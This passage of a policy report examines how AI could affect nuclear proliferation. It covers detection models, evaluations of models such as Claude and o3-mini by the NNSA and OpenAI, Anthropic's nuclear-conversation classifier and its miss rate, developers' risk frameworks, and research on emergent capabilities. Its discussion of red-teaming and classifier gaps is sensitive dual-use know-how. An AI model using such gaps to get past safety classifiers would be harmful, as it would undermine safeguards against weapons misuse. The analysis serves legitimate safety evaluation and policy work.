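Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and they are right to do so. They assumed the starting scores, the ceiling, the size of the upgrades and the effect of opportunism. Some of these assumptions guarantee that proliferators eventually win in every scenario, because their score heads towards 120 while the detectors' score never exceeds 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with the moonshot. The model can therefore only show when proliferators win.

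The moonshot's best result is less impressive than it looks. Under Limited AI, the detectors end the decade only about two points ahead, and if the same equations run for another four months with no further upgrades, the proliferators overtake them.

The growth rates come from real trends, including the spread of 3D printing, the gap between two OpenAI models and a seven-month doubling in some AI capabilities, but none of these measures anyone's ability to hide a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog also assume the same improvements in detection at all three speeds of AI progress, so an AI boom that transforms concealment within three years gives no extra help to the people searching satellite images. They expect bureaucracy to slow detection down, which is plausible, but faster AI progress would probably still bring it some benefit.

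The attempt rate has the most evidence behind it. Allison and Herzog guessed that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting a secret programme, which gives a total of about 0.05 a year, and they checked this total against history. The world has uncovered four major secret efforts since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but two of them began before then. The other two in 34 years give a rate of about 0.06 a year, close to the model's. Two cases are very few, though, and the count leaves out any programmes that nobody has found.

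The model may also understate the present risk. Allison and Herzog chose its detection curve to match the IAEA's target of detecting significant diversions of material about 90 per cent of the time. But at the 30-point gap they assume for today, their formula makes detection practically certain. If the chance of detection stayed at 90 per cent instead, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of an undetected attempt each decade, even if AI never improved again.

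One of their policy claims doesn't fit their equations either. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. In the model, risk is proportional to the chance of escaping detection, which would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent, reducing the risk by about 6 per cent.

The model is hard to apply to a sudden jump in design capability, mainly because P is a single score for everything that helps a proliferator evade detection. Design work is already hard to observe, which is one reason inspectors concentrate on the production of material, so a jump in design alone might hardly change the score. A broader jump that also made production easier to hide could bring the moment of overtaking forward. If it moved that moment from year 6.3 to year 3 in the slowest scenario, the ten-year chance of an undetected attempt would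 rise from 16 to about 27 per cent. These percentages include attempts that would fail for technical reasons.

### Theft and sabotage

An armed group can't realistically produce fissile material, so it would have to steal or buy it. At the 2025 workshops of the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, nuclear security experts consistently named theft of this material and sabotage of nuclear facilities as the most serious outcomes. Theft matters more to the question of who could get a nuclear weapon, because sabotage wouldn't give anyone one.

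The Frontier Model Forum describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats rather than a source of entirely new ones. In the Vienna Center's account, Case Lackner and Kara report general agreement that AI would mainly make attackers' preparations faster and better informed. They add that an attacker would probably still need physical access at the highest-risk facilities. These are the judgments of invited experts, and neither publication reports an experiment that measured how much AI helps.

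An accelerant could still matter if it arrived with a jump in design capability. In the invented example from the first section, raising the chance of a capable model from 0.1 to 0.9 made an armed group's overall chance nine times larger. If the same AI progress also raised the group's chance of obtaining material from 0.01 to 0.05, its overall chance would be 45 times larger, rising from about one in 4,200 to one in 93. Nobody knows whether AI would affect theft that much, but analysts who study each barrier separately could miss that the two increases multiply.

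Physical protection is the main reason to expect a smaller effect. Nuclear operators protect the most sensitive material most strictly, and they plan to detect intruders and delay them until guards can respond. The Forum judges that these physical barriers and long-established security systems substantially reduce the risk from AI, and it does not see the same advantage in biology or computer security. AI planning tools might help an intruder, but the people who test a site's defences can use them too.

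Case Lackner and Kara expect most of the responsibility to fall on the nuclear security community. AI developers cannot foresee every misuse, since nuclear facilities differ and keep many details secret, and safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection against a determined user. This conclusion favors the AI developers whose association funded the workshops, but the reasons for it are sound. Governments also face a difficult decision about how much information on nuclear facilities to publish, because the public has a legitimate interest in their safety.

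A state or group might also steal secret design information through a cyberattack, which becomes more worrying as AI systems get better at hacking.

### What AI offers the inspectors

Hidden programmes leave traces in trade records, satellite images and other data, often far more than human analysts can read. Between 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research organisation in Washington, tested machine learning on publicly available trade data. According to Shaw and colleagues, the software identified twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work, and saved analysts hundreds of hours. When the researchers applied it to more than four million records, it helped them find 50 new leads.

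A lead is only a reason to look more closely, and the result would mean more if Shaw and colleagues had reported how many of the 50 were real. False alarms are a serious problem when almost all trade is innocent. Software that wrongly flagged one record in a thousand would produce 4,000 false leads to check from four million records. The reduction to 50 leads suggests that the method can be selective, but doesn't show how many guilty parties it missed.

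The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already uses machine learning to help tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. Shaw and colleagues also describe how a team led by the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis located a North Korean plant that appeared to assemble mobile missile launchers. The team built a computer model of the building from a propaganda video and matched it to satellite images. This took a lot of human skill, some of which AI might eventually replace. But the plant made vehicles rather than fissile material, so the case doesn't show that outsiders could use public information to find a hidden enrichment plant.

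Institutions may limit these gains more than technology does. As Allison and Herzog point out, a promising algorithm can sit unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty, companies protect commercial secrets and inspectors check that it works. Some of this delay is worthwhile, because accusing a country of secretly building a bomb could start a war, and inspectors need to be able to explain how they reached that conclusion.

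### Finding a programme is not the same as stopping it

The model measures success by detection, but better detection gives governments more time, which they may not use well. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though its programme was widely known. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate its programme away have not succeeded so far.

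They are also finding it harder to cooperate. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus on a final document. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still sees some room for agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, because concern about AI has already produced modest cooperation outside traditional arms control.

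The April 2026 conference at Asilomar produced one attempt to set common standards, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The first two of its seven principles give priority to human survival and keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. The others cover stronger nonproliferation, developers' responsibilities, verification, international inclusion, and protection against disinformation and attacks on facilities.

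Several of these principles apply to a jump in AI capability. Developers should assess a new model before release, including whether it lowers practical barriers to proliferation, and should support stronger oversight as risks increase. Inspectors may use AI, but must be able to explain its results and remain accountable for their decisions. They must also protect their models, because a proliferator who obtained one could use it to learn how to avoid detection. Governments and companies should build resilience against attacks intended to steal material or sabotage facilities.

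The conference's secretariat adopted the principles after discussions among the participants, but companies and governments don't have to follow them. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need limits. They complain that companies have often failed to restrict their own commercially valuable models. The principles are also less independent of the other evidence than they may appear, because Herzog co-wrote the proliferation model and Douglas Shaw, who also helped write the principles, led NTI's interview study.

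The principle on international inclusion has perhaps the most practical advice for dealing with threshold states. Berke and colleagues recommend that anyone who restricts access to dangerous capabilities also try to reduce the incentives for acquiring them. A limit on AI models cannot take away material a state already has, but a credible security guarantee might persuade its government not to build a bomb with it.

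## What have tests of AI systems found about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons?

Much of the evidence so far about AI and weapons programmes has been expert opinion. Tests of AI models can improve on it because they show how a model responds to requests for dangerous help. Developers usually group these tests as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so making one doesn't require a nuclear weapon design. A single result for "radiological and nuclear" threats may therefore mostly concern radiological weapons, which are easier to make.

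*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test for misuse: expert red teaming, human uplift trials, and automated assessments that put fixed questions to a model and score the answers. Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much AI would help an attacker, but their results depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. The paper calls the field "methodologically immature", partly because testers often don't explain their methods.

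Tests of the same product can also measure different things. A model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it, and a separate classifier may check for conversations in which a refusal fails. Good results for the refusals or the classifier suggest that the product is safe as its developer runs it, but they don't show what dangerous knowledge the model has.

### Testing Claude with classified knowledge

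The NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's newest models, in April 2024. Its experts looked for ways people could misuse the model, including to develop weapons. The tests took place in a top-secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* revealed the tests that November. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2025 Anthropic said the evaluations were continuing.

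Because these tests take place in a classified setting, the NNSA's experts can compare a model's answers with what the government knows from building and testing real weapons, which a company could not do alone.

That advantage is also why the results are secret. If the NNSA announced that a model had correctly answered a question about a classified detail, anyone could ask the model the same question and treat its answer as confirmed by the US government. Livermore's managers took similar care not to give hints during the Nth Country Experiment. Announcing the wrong answers would also be risky, since it would help people rule out mistakes. Even a general statement that one model had done unusually well would help would-be proliferators choose a model.

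Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, citing their sensitivity, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public therefore can't tell whether the NNSA found nothing worrying, found a problem that Anthropic fixed, or found one that remains. Anthropic's later releases don't answer that question, because a company can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards and releasing the model anyway. Its decision to build a nuclear classifier doesn't answer it either, because a classifier would have been a sensible precaution even after a good result.

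In its public account, Anthropic also doesn't specify which users it fears could obtain "dangerous technical knowledge", or what they could do with it that they couldn't do before. A classifier meant to stop an amateur from learning basic facts would be very different from one meant to stop a threshold state's physicists from finishing a design. The amateur almost certainly has no fissile material, so stopping the physicists would matter more, but that classifier would have to recognise advanced technical work by people who have innocent reasons for doing much of it.

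### A filter that catches 94.8 per cent

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build the classifier together. The agency listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they turned it into software that labels conversations in real time.

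Checking the classifier was harder because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. They used invented test prompts instead, which Anthropic generated from examples the agency supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

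In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that the classifier labelled the remaining 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations as benign.

These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If p is the share of prompts that were concerning, and the classifier made no mistakes on the rest, then

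0.948p + (1 − p) = 0.962

which gives p ≈ 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare among its users. The overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent is therefore specific to an artificial mixture and would be different in ordinary use.

The absence of false alarms is also less conclusive than it sounds, because a set of 300 prompts with this mixture would contain only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. As with the trade records, even a small false-alarm rate matters. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 nuclear conversations, 20 of them concerning, a classifier with the same detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 19 of the 20, along with about 1,000 harmless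 ones.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, where it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second step, called hierarchical summarization, reviews several flagged conversations together, and with this extra context the system correctly identified them as discussions of current affairs. A first filter that makes mistakes can be acceptable if a second check catches them, but Anthropic gave no error rates for live traffic, so outsiders can't judge how well the two steps work together.

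The classifier also caught concerning prompts after deployment. Anthropic's example is of its own red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying questions and didn't know the classifier was running. The test was fair in that they couldn't adapt their questions to the classifier, but they had no reason to hide what they were doing, whereas a real proliferator would.

These percentages measure how well the classifier sorts conversations, not what Claude could reveal about nuclear weapons. The classifier could score 94.8 per cent whether or not the model could design a bomb. Each conversation it misses could matter a lot if the model has that capability, but the missed 5.2 per cent hardly matter if the model could reveal little that is dangerous. The published figures would be much more informative alongside the NNSA's red-teaming results, which the government can't easily release.

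### OpenAI's tests without classified information

OpenAI has published more about its nuclear tests, but its testers did not use classified information. The best public example is in the *o3-mini system card*, a document released in January 2025 that describes how OpenAI tested the model. OpenAI asked ten radiological and nuclear experts to hold free-form conversations with o3-mini and find out where it could help someone create a weapon. They used a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, which tests the model's knowledge better than using the released product would.

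The experts first completed a screening quiz and training on OpenAI's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical). They held 123 conversations, rating 61 Low and 54 Medium, and initially rated the other eight High. Several further expert reviews downgraded all eight. When OpenAI gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the version with safeguards, the responses were all rated Low and were mostly refusals.

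OpenAI doesn't explain why the reviewers disagreed with the first ratings. A second expert might have known, when the first didn't, that an alarming answer was wrong or was available in any library. But reviewers who work only with public information can't recognise an error that only the weapons laboratories know about.

OpenAI concludes in the system card that o3-mini with its safeguards cannot meaningfully help to develop radiological or nuclear weapons. This conclusion applies to a model that refuses. The version without safeguards may still have been useful, since experts rated 44 per cent of its conversations Medium even before the eight downgrades. OpenAI acknowledges that its lack of classified information limited what it could assess, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA.

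OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to nonproliferation. The other has 87 questions intended to require expert or tacit knowledge. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets and did not put them online, so models could not have memorised the answers. Compared with OpenAI's earlier model o1, o3-mini did about as well on the first set and about 10 per cent worse on the second.

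A month later OpenAI gave the same questions to deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. According to OpenAI's *deep research system card*, the system scored 3 per cent better than o1 on the engineering questions and 74 per cent on the expert ones, the highest result of any model tested. OpenAI again concluded that the system could not meaningfully help make a weapon, and repeated its warning about what OpenAI could test. It also stressed that fissile material is difficult to obtain.

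The score of 74 per cent is hard to interpret. The test had only 87 questions, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Most of its nine topics concern radiological threats, sabotage or evading detectors rather than making a nuclear weapon. OpenAI's discussion gives no score for human experts, so a reader can't tell whether a specialist would do better or worse.

A more basic problem with testing tacit knowledge this way is that a written question can only include what someone has put into words. Such questions are still useful because knowing obscure facts helps, but a model could answer them all and still lack an experienced designer's judgement.

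Other developers' public tests have focused more on materials than on design. Amazon (2025) hired an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, to test its Nova models on radiological and nuclear topics. The firm began with red teaming on how people outside government might acquire or use illicit material, then ran uplift studies. This focus makes sense if material is the main obstacle, but it means the tests did not target the knowledge a threshold state would lack.

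### Why did OpenAI stop tracking nuclear risk?

OpenAI's first safety framework, a beta version, listed nuclear threats with chemical, biological and radiological ones as a Tracked Risk Category. On 15 April 2025, the company moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a "research category". The tracked categories in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

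OpenAI measures tracked capabilities each time it releases a model the framework covers, and it commits to particular safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. For research categories, it studies the threat, develops better tests and shares summaries of findings where feasible. If a model did show dangerous nuclear ability, the framework's suggested response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

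OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI doesn't say which of them nuclear risk fails, so the last column of the table is inferred from OpenAI's explanation and the history of weapons programmes.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does nuclear risk meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm | Probably for a threshold state, doubtful for a lone amateur |
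| Measurable | Tests that closely follow the potential for harm | Not outside a classified setting |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes |
| Net new | An outcome the same actor could not achieve, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Depends on the actor, since capable physicists can design a first bomb without AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm that no feasible measure can prevent once it begins | Yes |

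OpenAI's explanation fits the measurement criterion best. The company argues that basic design information is public, but that the knowledge needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified, and the physical barriers are high. For these reasons, it says, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which accompanied the change, describes the tracked categories as those with mature tests and existing safeguards.

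This decision has some merit. A company that set a nuclear threshold without a valid test would be offering a false assurance, and time spent on it might come at the expense of biology, where the company can measure more. But how easily a company can measure a danger has little to do with how serious the danger is. The decision could also make a sudden jump harder to notice, because developers are most likely to notice one if they run the same test on every new model, and OpenAI promised to do this for its tracked categories but not for nuclear weapons.

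In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document does list nuclear weapons among the risks it covers. It also uses a lower bar for harm than the older framework, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

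Yet the document sets no specific threshold for nuclear weapons. It divides CBRN capabilities into three tiers. Models in the first tier give little advantage over a search engine or modest help to experts. Models in the second can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Models in the third can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A model that could help a novice design a 1945-style atomic bomb would not obviously reach the second tier, since the bomb is neither biological nor chemical, or the third, since it isn't new.

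OpenAI addresses this gap in a paragraph that closely follows its 2025 explanation. It says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and will keep researching nuclear ones and consulting national security specialists. So the company's public position on nuclear testing hardly changed in the thirteen months between the two documents, although its models improved a good deal.

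### Why is biology easier to test?

OpenAI said in its system cards from early 2025 that it concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because they have the lowest barriers to entry of the catastrophic threats. Biology has no real equivalent to fissile material. The starting materials for biological weapons are generally easier to obtain than highly enriched uranium, so knowledge and laboratory skill make up more of the difficulty.

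The probability formula from the first section shows why this matters. With the armed group's invented numbers, raising the chance of a capable model from 0.1 to 0.9 increased its overall chance of a nuclear weapon by about 0.2 percentage points. If only the chance of obtaining material were different, at 0.5 instead of 0.01, the same improvement in AI would add almost 10 percentage points. The overall chance becomes nine times as large in both cases, but the increase in percentage points is 50 times larger when material is no longer the main obstacle.

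Biology is also easier to study. Testers can publish many of their methods, compare models with practising scientists and have people try harmless versions of the laboratory work. For o3-mini, OpenAI listed ten kinds of chemical and biological evaluation and three kinds of nuclear evaluation. Seven biology experts spent a week answering difficult questions with help from a version of the model without safeguards. All of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, though it sometimes invented details. A month later, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

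The same tests showed a gap between the systems' knowledge and their practical ability. Deep research scored above the average human on questions about problems in virology experiments. But when it had to explain in its own words what had gone wrong with a procedure, it scored 28 per cent, compared with a median of 42 per cent for scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. OpenAI said o3-mini couldn't replace the hands-on skills that a biological weapon requires.

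Hong and colleagues have since measured this gap in a randomised trial in a real laboratory, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on tasks that represent a virology workflow, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference of about one person.

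So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could hardly have detected a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues then combined the results of the individual tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced the novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it also deserves less trust than a main comparison specified in advance.

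The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It can't show the same for the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. It is also of limited relevance to nuclear design. Laboratory work resembles manufacturing a weapon, where tacit knowledge matters most, whereas a first bomb design consists of calculations, drawings and written specifications. Models are probably better at producing documents than at guiding a novice through physical work.

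Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Neither covers nuclear weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to attackers with ample resources, but had not crossed CB-2.

CB-1 is the more relevant of the two for a nuclear comparison, because a first-generation atomic bomb is a known weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a view emerging from Anthropic's red teaming of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that the model could multiply a researcher's efforts but not produce truly novel insights. That limit is less reassuring for a first-generation bomb than for weapons nobody has invented, because three physicists designed such a bomb in the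 1960s from published science.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had shut down several apparent attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Some of this research may have been innocent, and the attempts don't show how much Claude would have helped. But the users were scientists, which makes tests on complete novices seem too narrow.

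Chemical weapons have had less attention than biological ones. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI prioritized biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and decided to use the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. This saves effort but assumes that a model's abilities in the two areas improve together. A model trained on a lot of biology might be much better at biological tasks than chemical ones.

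### Could anyone run a nuclear uplift trial?

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an uplift exercise with one scenario each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants drew up plans on the first day. One group returned on the second day and worked on its plans for another four hours, this time with an AI model whose identity the organisers had disguised. Specialists then assessed the plans. The four scenarios produced 6,829 conversations with the model.

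This design measures what people produce with a model's help, which is closer to uplift than a multiple-choice score is. Most people can improve a plan if they have four more hours, so the design needs a way to separate the model's effect from that of a second attempt. In the nuclear scenario, participants had to plan how to obtain and move fissile material but did not have to design a weapon, so the exercise can't show whether a model gives people the ability to design one.

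The Nth Country Experiment is the closest thing to a trial of nuclear weapon design. It had no comparison group, but it gives a rough idea of what good physicists could do without AI. A modern version would randomly assign teams of physicists to work with or without a frontier model, then have experienced weapons designers grade the results. A trial with 20 teams would take about 60 person-years if each took as long as Livermore's, though AI and modern computers would presumably shorten that.

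Such a trial would have to be secret and would be dangerous. Every successful team would add to the number of people who know how to design a bomb and produce another design to protect. A government could reduce the risk and cost by testing separate pieces of the work with people who already have clearances. But those best placed to take part would already know many of the answers, so they would be poor stand-ins for a foreign team seeking its first weapon.

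### How much can secrecy excuse?

Governments have good reason to withhold the questions in a test of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge, the model's answers and the grades for each topic. They may also need to withhold the overall result. If officials announced every reassuring result and said nothing after a worrying one, people would soon infer that silence meant a worrying result. To avoid this, officials would have to publish the result every time or never, and publishing a worrying result would alert people who want a weapon to a model that might help them.

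The NNSA and developers could publish some details of a test without revealing anything about bomb design, such as which models were tested, when, and whether the testers used a version that doesn't refuse requests. They could also explain which actors they worry about and what kind of result would delay a release. Outsiders could then judge whether the test addressed a realistic danger, even if they never learned the outcome.

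The Nth Country Experiment offers a precedent, since its published records showed how the physicists had worked and that they had succeeded, without revealing the design. But those records came out decades later, when they could no longer direct anyone to a particular library. A similar disclosure about a current AI model would be riskier, though more because of the result than the method.

Public information about government testing has become scarcer in some ways. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News reported in September that the administration had finished its framework for these tests but kept it confidential, and that neither the companies nor the government had to publish the results or even confirm that a test had taken place. The Center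 for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework. Protecting secret weapon data might justify withholding parts of the framework, but hardly all of it, since it covers the testing of AI models in general.

The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, has argued for more evidence and better communication. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Its earlier *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who found that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. The meeting was mainly about AI in the command of nuclear forces,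 but the same gaps in knowledge make it hard to design a good proliferation test.

The federation suggests regular channels for sharing information among the government, AI developers, national laboratories and outside experts. For weapon design, the outside experts would need security clearances and enough independence to criticise both the NNSA and the companies. They could read the full results and publish only a judgement on whether the tests were sound. The public would still have to trust the experts, but would no longer rely entirely on the company that sells the model and the agency that helped build its safeguards.

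## Does AI capability grow in jumps or along trends?

Testing each new model for dangerous abilities gives a developer useful warning if those abilities grow gradually from one model to the next. But if a model can go from incompetent to expert in a single release, a reassuring result this year is a poor guide to next year's models. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which pattern better describes language models.

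### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues began the argument in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale (mostly their size and the computing power used to train them), then rises well above chance. Extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. They also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that many abilities improve smoothly, some get worse with scale and others never rise above chance.

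Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be an artifact of the scoring. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found sharp jumps when researchers used all-or-nothing scores such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The probability the model assigned to each correct piece of the answer improved smoothly. On this view, a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum right is making progress, even though exact match scores its answer as zero.

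Smooth scores can also mislead. Du and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a multiple-choice score should measure whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones, and that some smooth scores don't. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, so lower is better. They compare two models that ignore the questions, one scoring 1.5 and the other 0.75. On a four-option test, a model would score 1.5 by always putting all its probability on the first option, and 0.75 by giving each option 25 per cent. The second model has half the error of the first, but neither can tell right options from wrong ones. A graph of Brier scores could therefore show gradual improvement before a model had learned anything about the questions.

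Averaging can also hide gradual change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance fell and then recovered as models grew. On easy ones, it rose, fell and then rose steadily. At first the two patterns cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once the models began improving on the easy questions again. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict where the sharp rise would begin, so at least some abilities that seem unpredictable from overall scores can be predicted from scores separated by difficulty.

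Some jumps may still be real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size several times from different random starting points. For some skills, the models split into a group that learned the skill and a group that failed, even when scored on a continuous scale. Larger models were more likely to succeed. If 10 per cent of models learn a skill at one size, 50 per cent at the next and 90 per cent at the largest, the average rises steadily. But a developer that can afford only one training run at each size will get a model that either has the skill or lacks it. Zhao and colleagues also found that the split can appear at sizes well below the one where most runs succeed, so a developer could get a model with the skill early by luck.

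*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines how skills develop within a single training run. The overall error falls smoothly, but some skills appear abruptly and at unpredictable times, when the model learns which earlier words to use to predict the next one. The models had between 14 million and 410 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and nobody has shown that a complex skill such as engineering design depends on a single pattern of this kind.

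Both sides now seem to have been partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal workings. Researchers don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. This may matter less for policy than it seems, because an official who cares whether a model can complete a dangerous task has good reason to use an all-or-nothing score.

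### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps and all of them must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing the task is

P(success) = p^50

At 90 per cent reliability per step, the chance of completing the whole task is about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent, it is about 60 per cent. An improvement that looks modest at each step can therefore make success on the whole task go from very unlikely to more likely than not.

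The table shows an invented system that improves steadily, with its error rate halving every year. The last column gives the number of steps it could complete half the time.

| Year | Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 5 | 98.75% | 53% | 55 |

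Someone who ran the whole task ten times a year would almost certainly see only failures in the first two years, perhaps one success in the third and about five in the fifth, which would look like a breakthrough. But someone who tracked the last column would see it double every year and could have predicted the fifth year from the first three. Steady growth in capability can therefore surprise people who measure only success on the whole task, which explains why researchers like to measure AI by the length of task it can complete.

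Real tasks don't fit the formula exactly, because a system that notices its mistakes can correct them. If a system that is 98 per cent reliable at each step learns to catch and repair half of its errors, it becomes 99 per cent reliable. Its chance of completing 50 steps then rises from 36 to 60 per cent, even though it has learned nothing new about any particular step. A change in training that improves self-checking could therefore produce sudden gains in many long tasks at once.

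A single missing step has a stronger effect. If a system does 49 steps of a 50-step task with 99 per cent reliability each but can never do the last, its chance of success is zero however good it gets at the other 49. Once it learns the last step reliably, its chance jumps to about 61 per cent. A record of completed tasks would have given no warning of this, but testing each step separately would have shown that only one was missing.

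### What the averages show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so that a model gets more credit for doing well on hard tests. Epoch uses the following form of it for a related index of mathematical ability:

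P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best score on the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though Epoch warns that its data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer and are trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Epoch finds that the best score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

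The individual records in Epoch's data are close to the trend line. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Between them, no new record beat the previous one by more than about 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the trend rate. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists OpenAI's newest model at 167. That step was larger, at about 4.5 points, but it came nearly three months after the previous record. Recent scores have margins of error of about three points either way, so little can be concluded from any single step.

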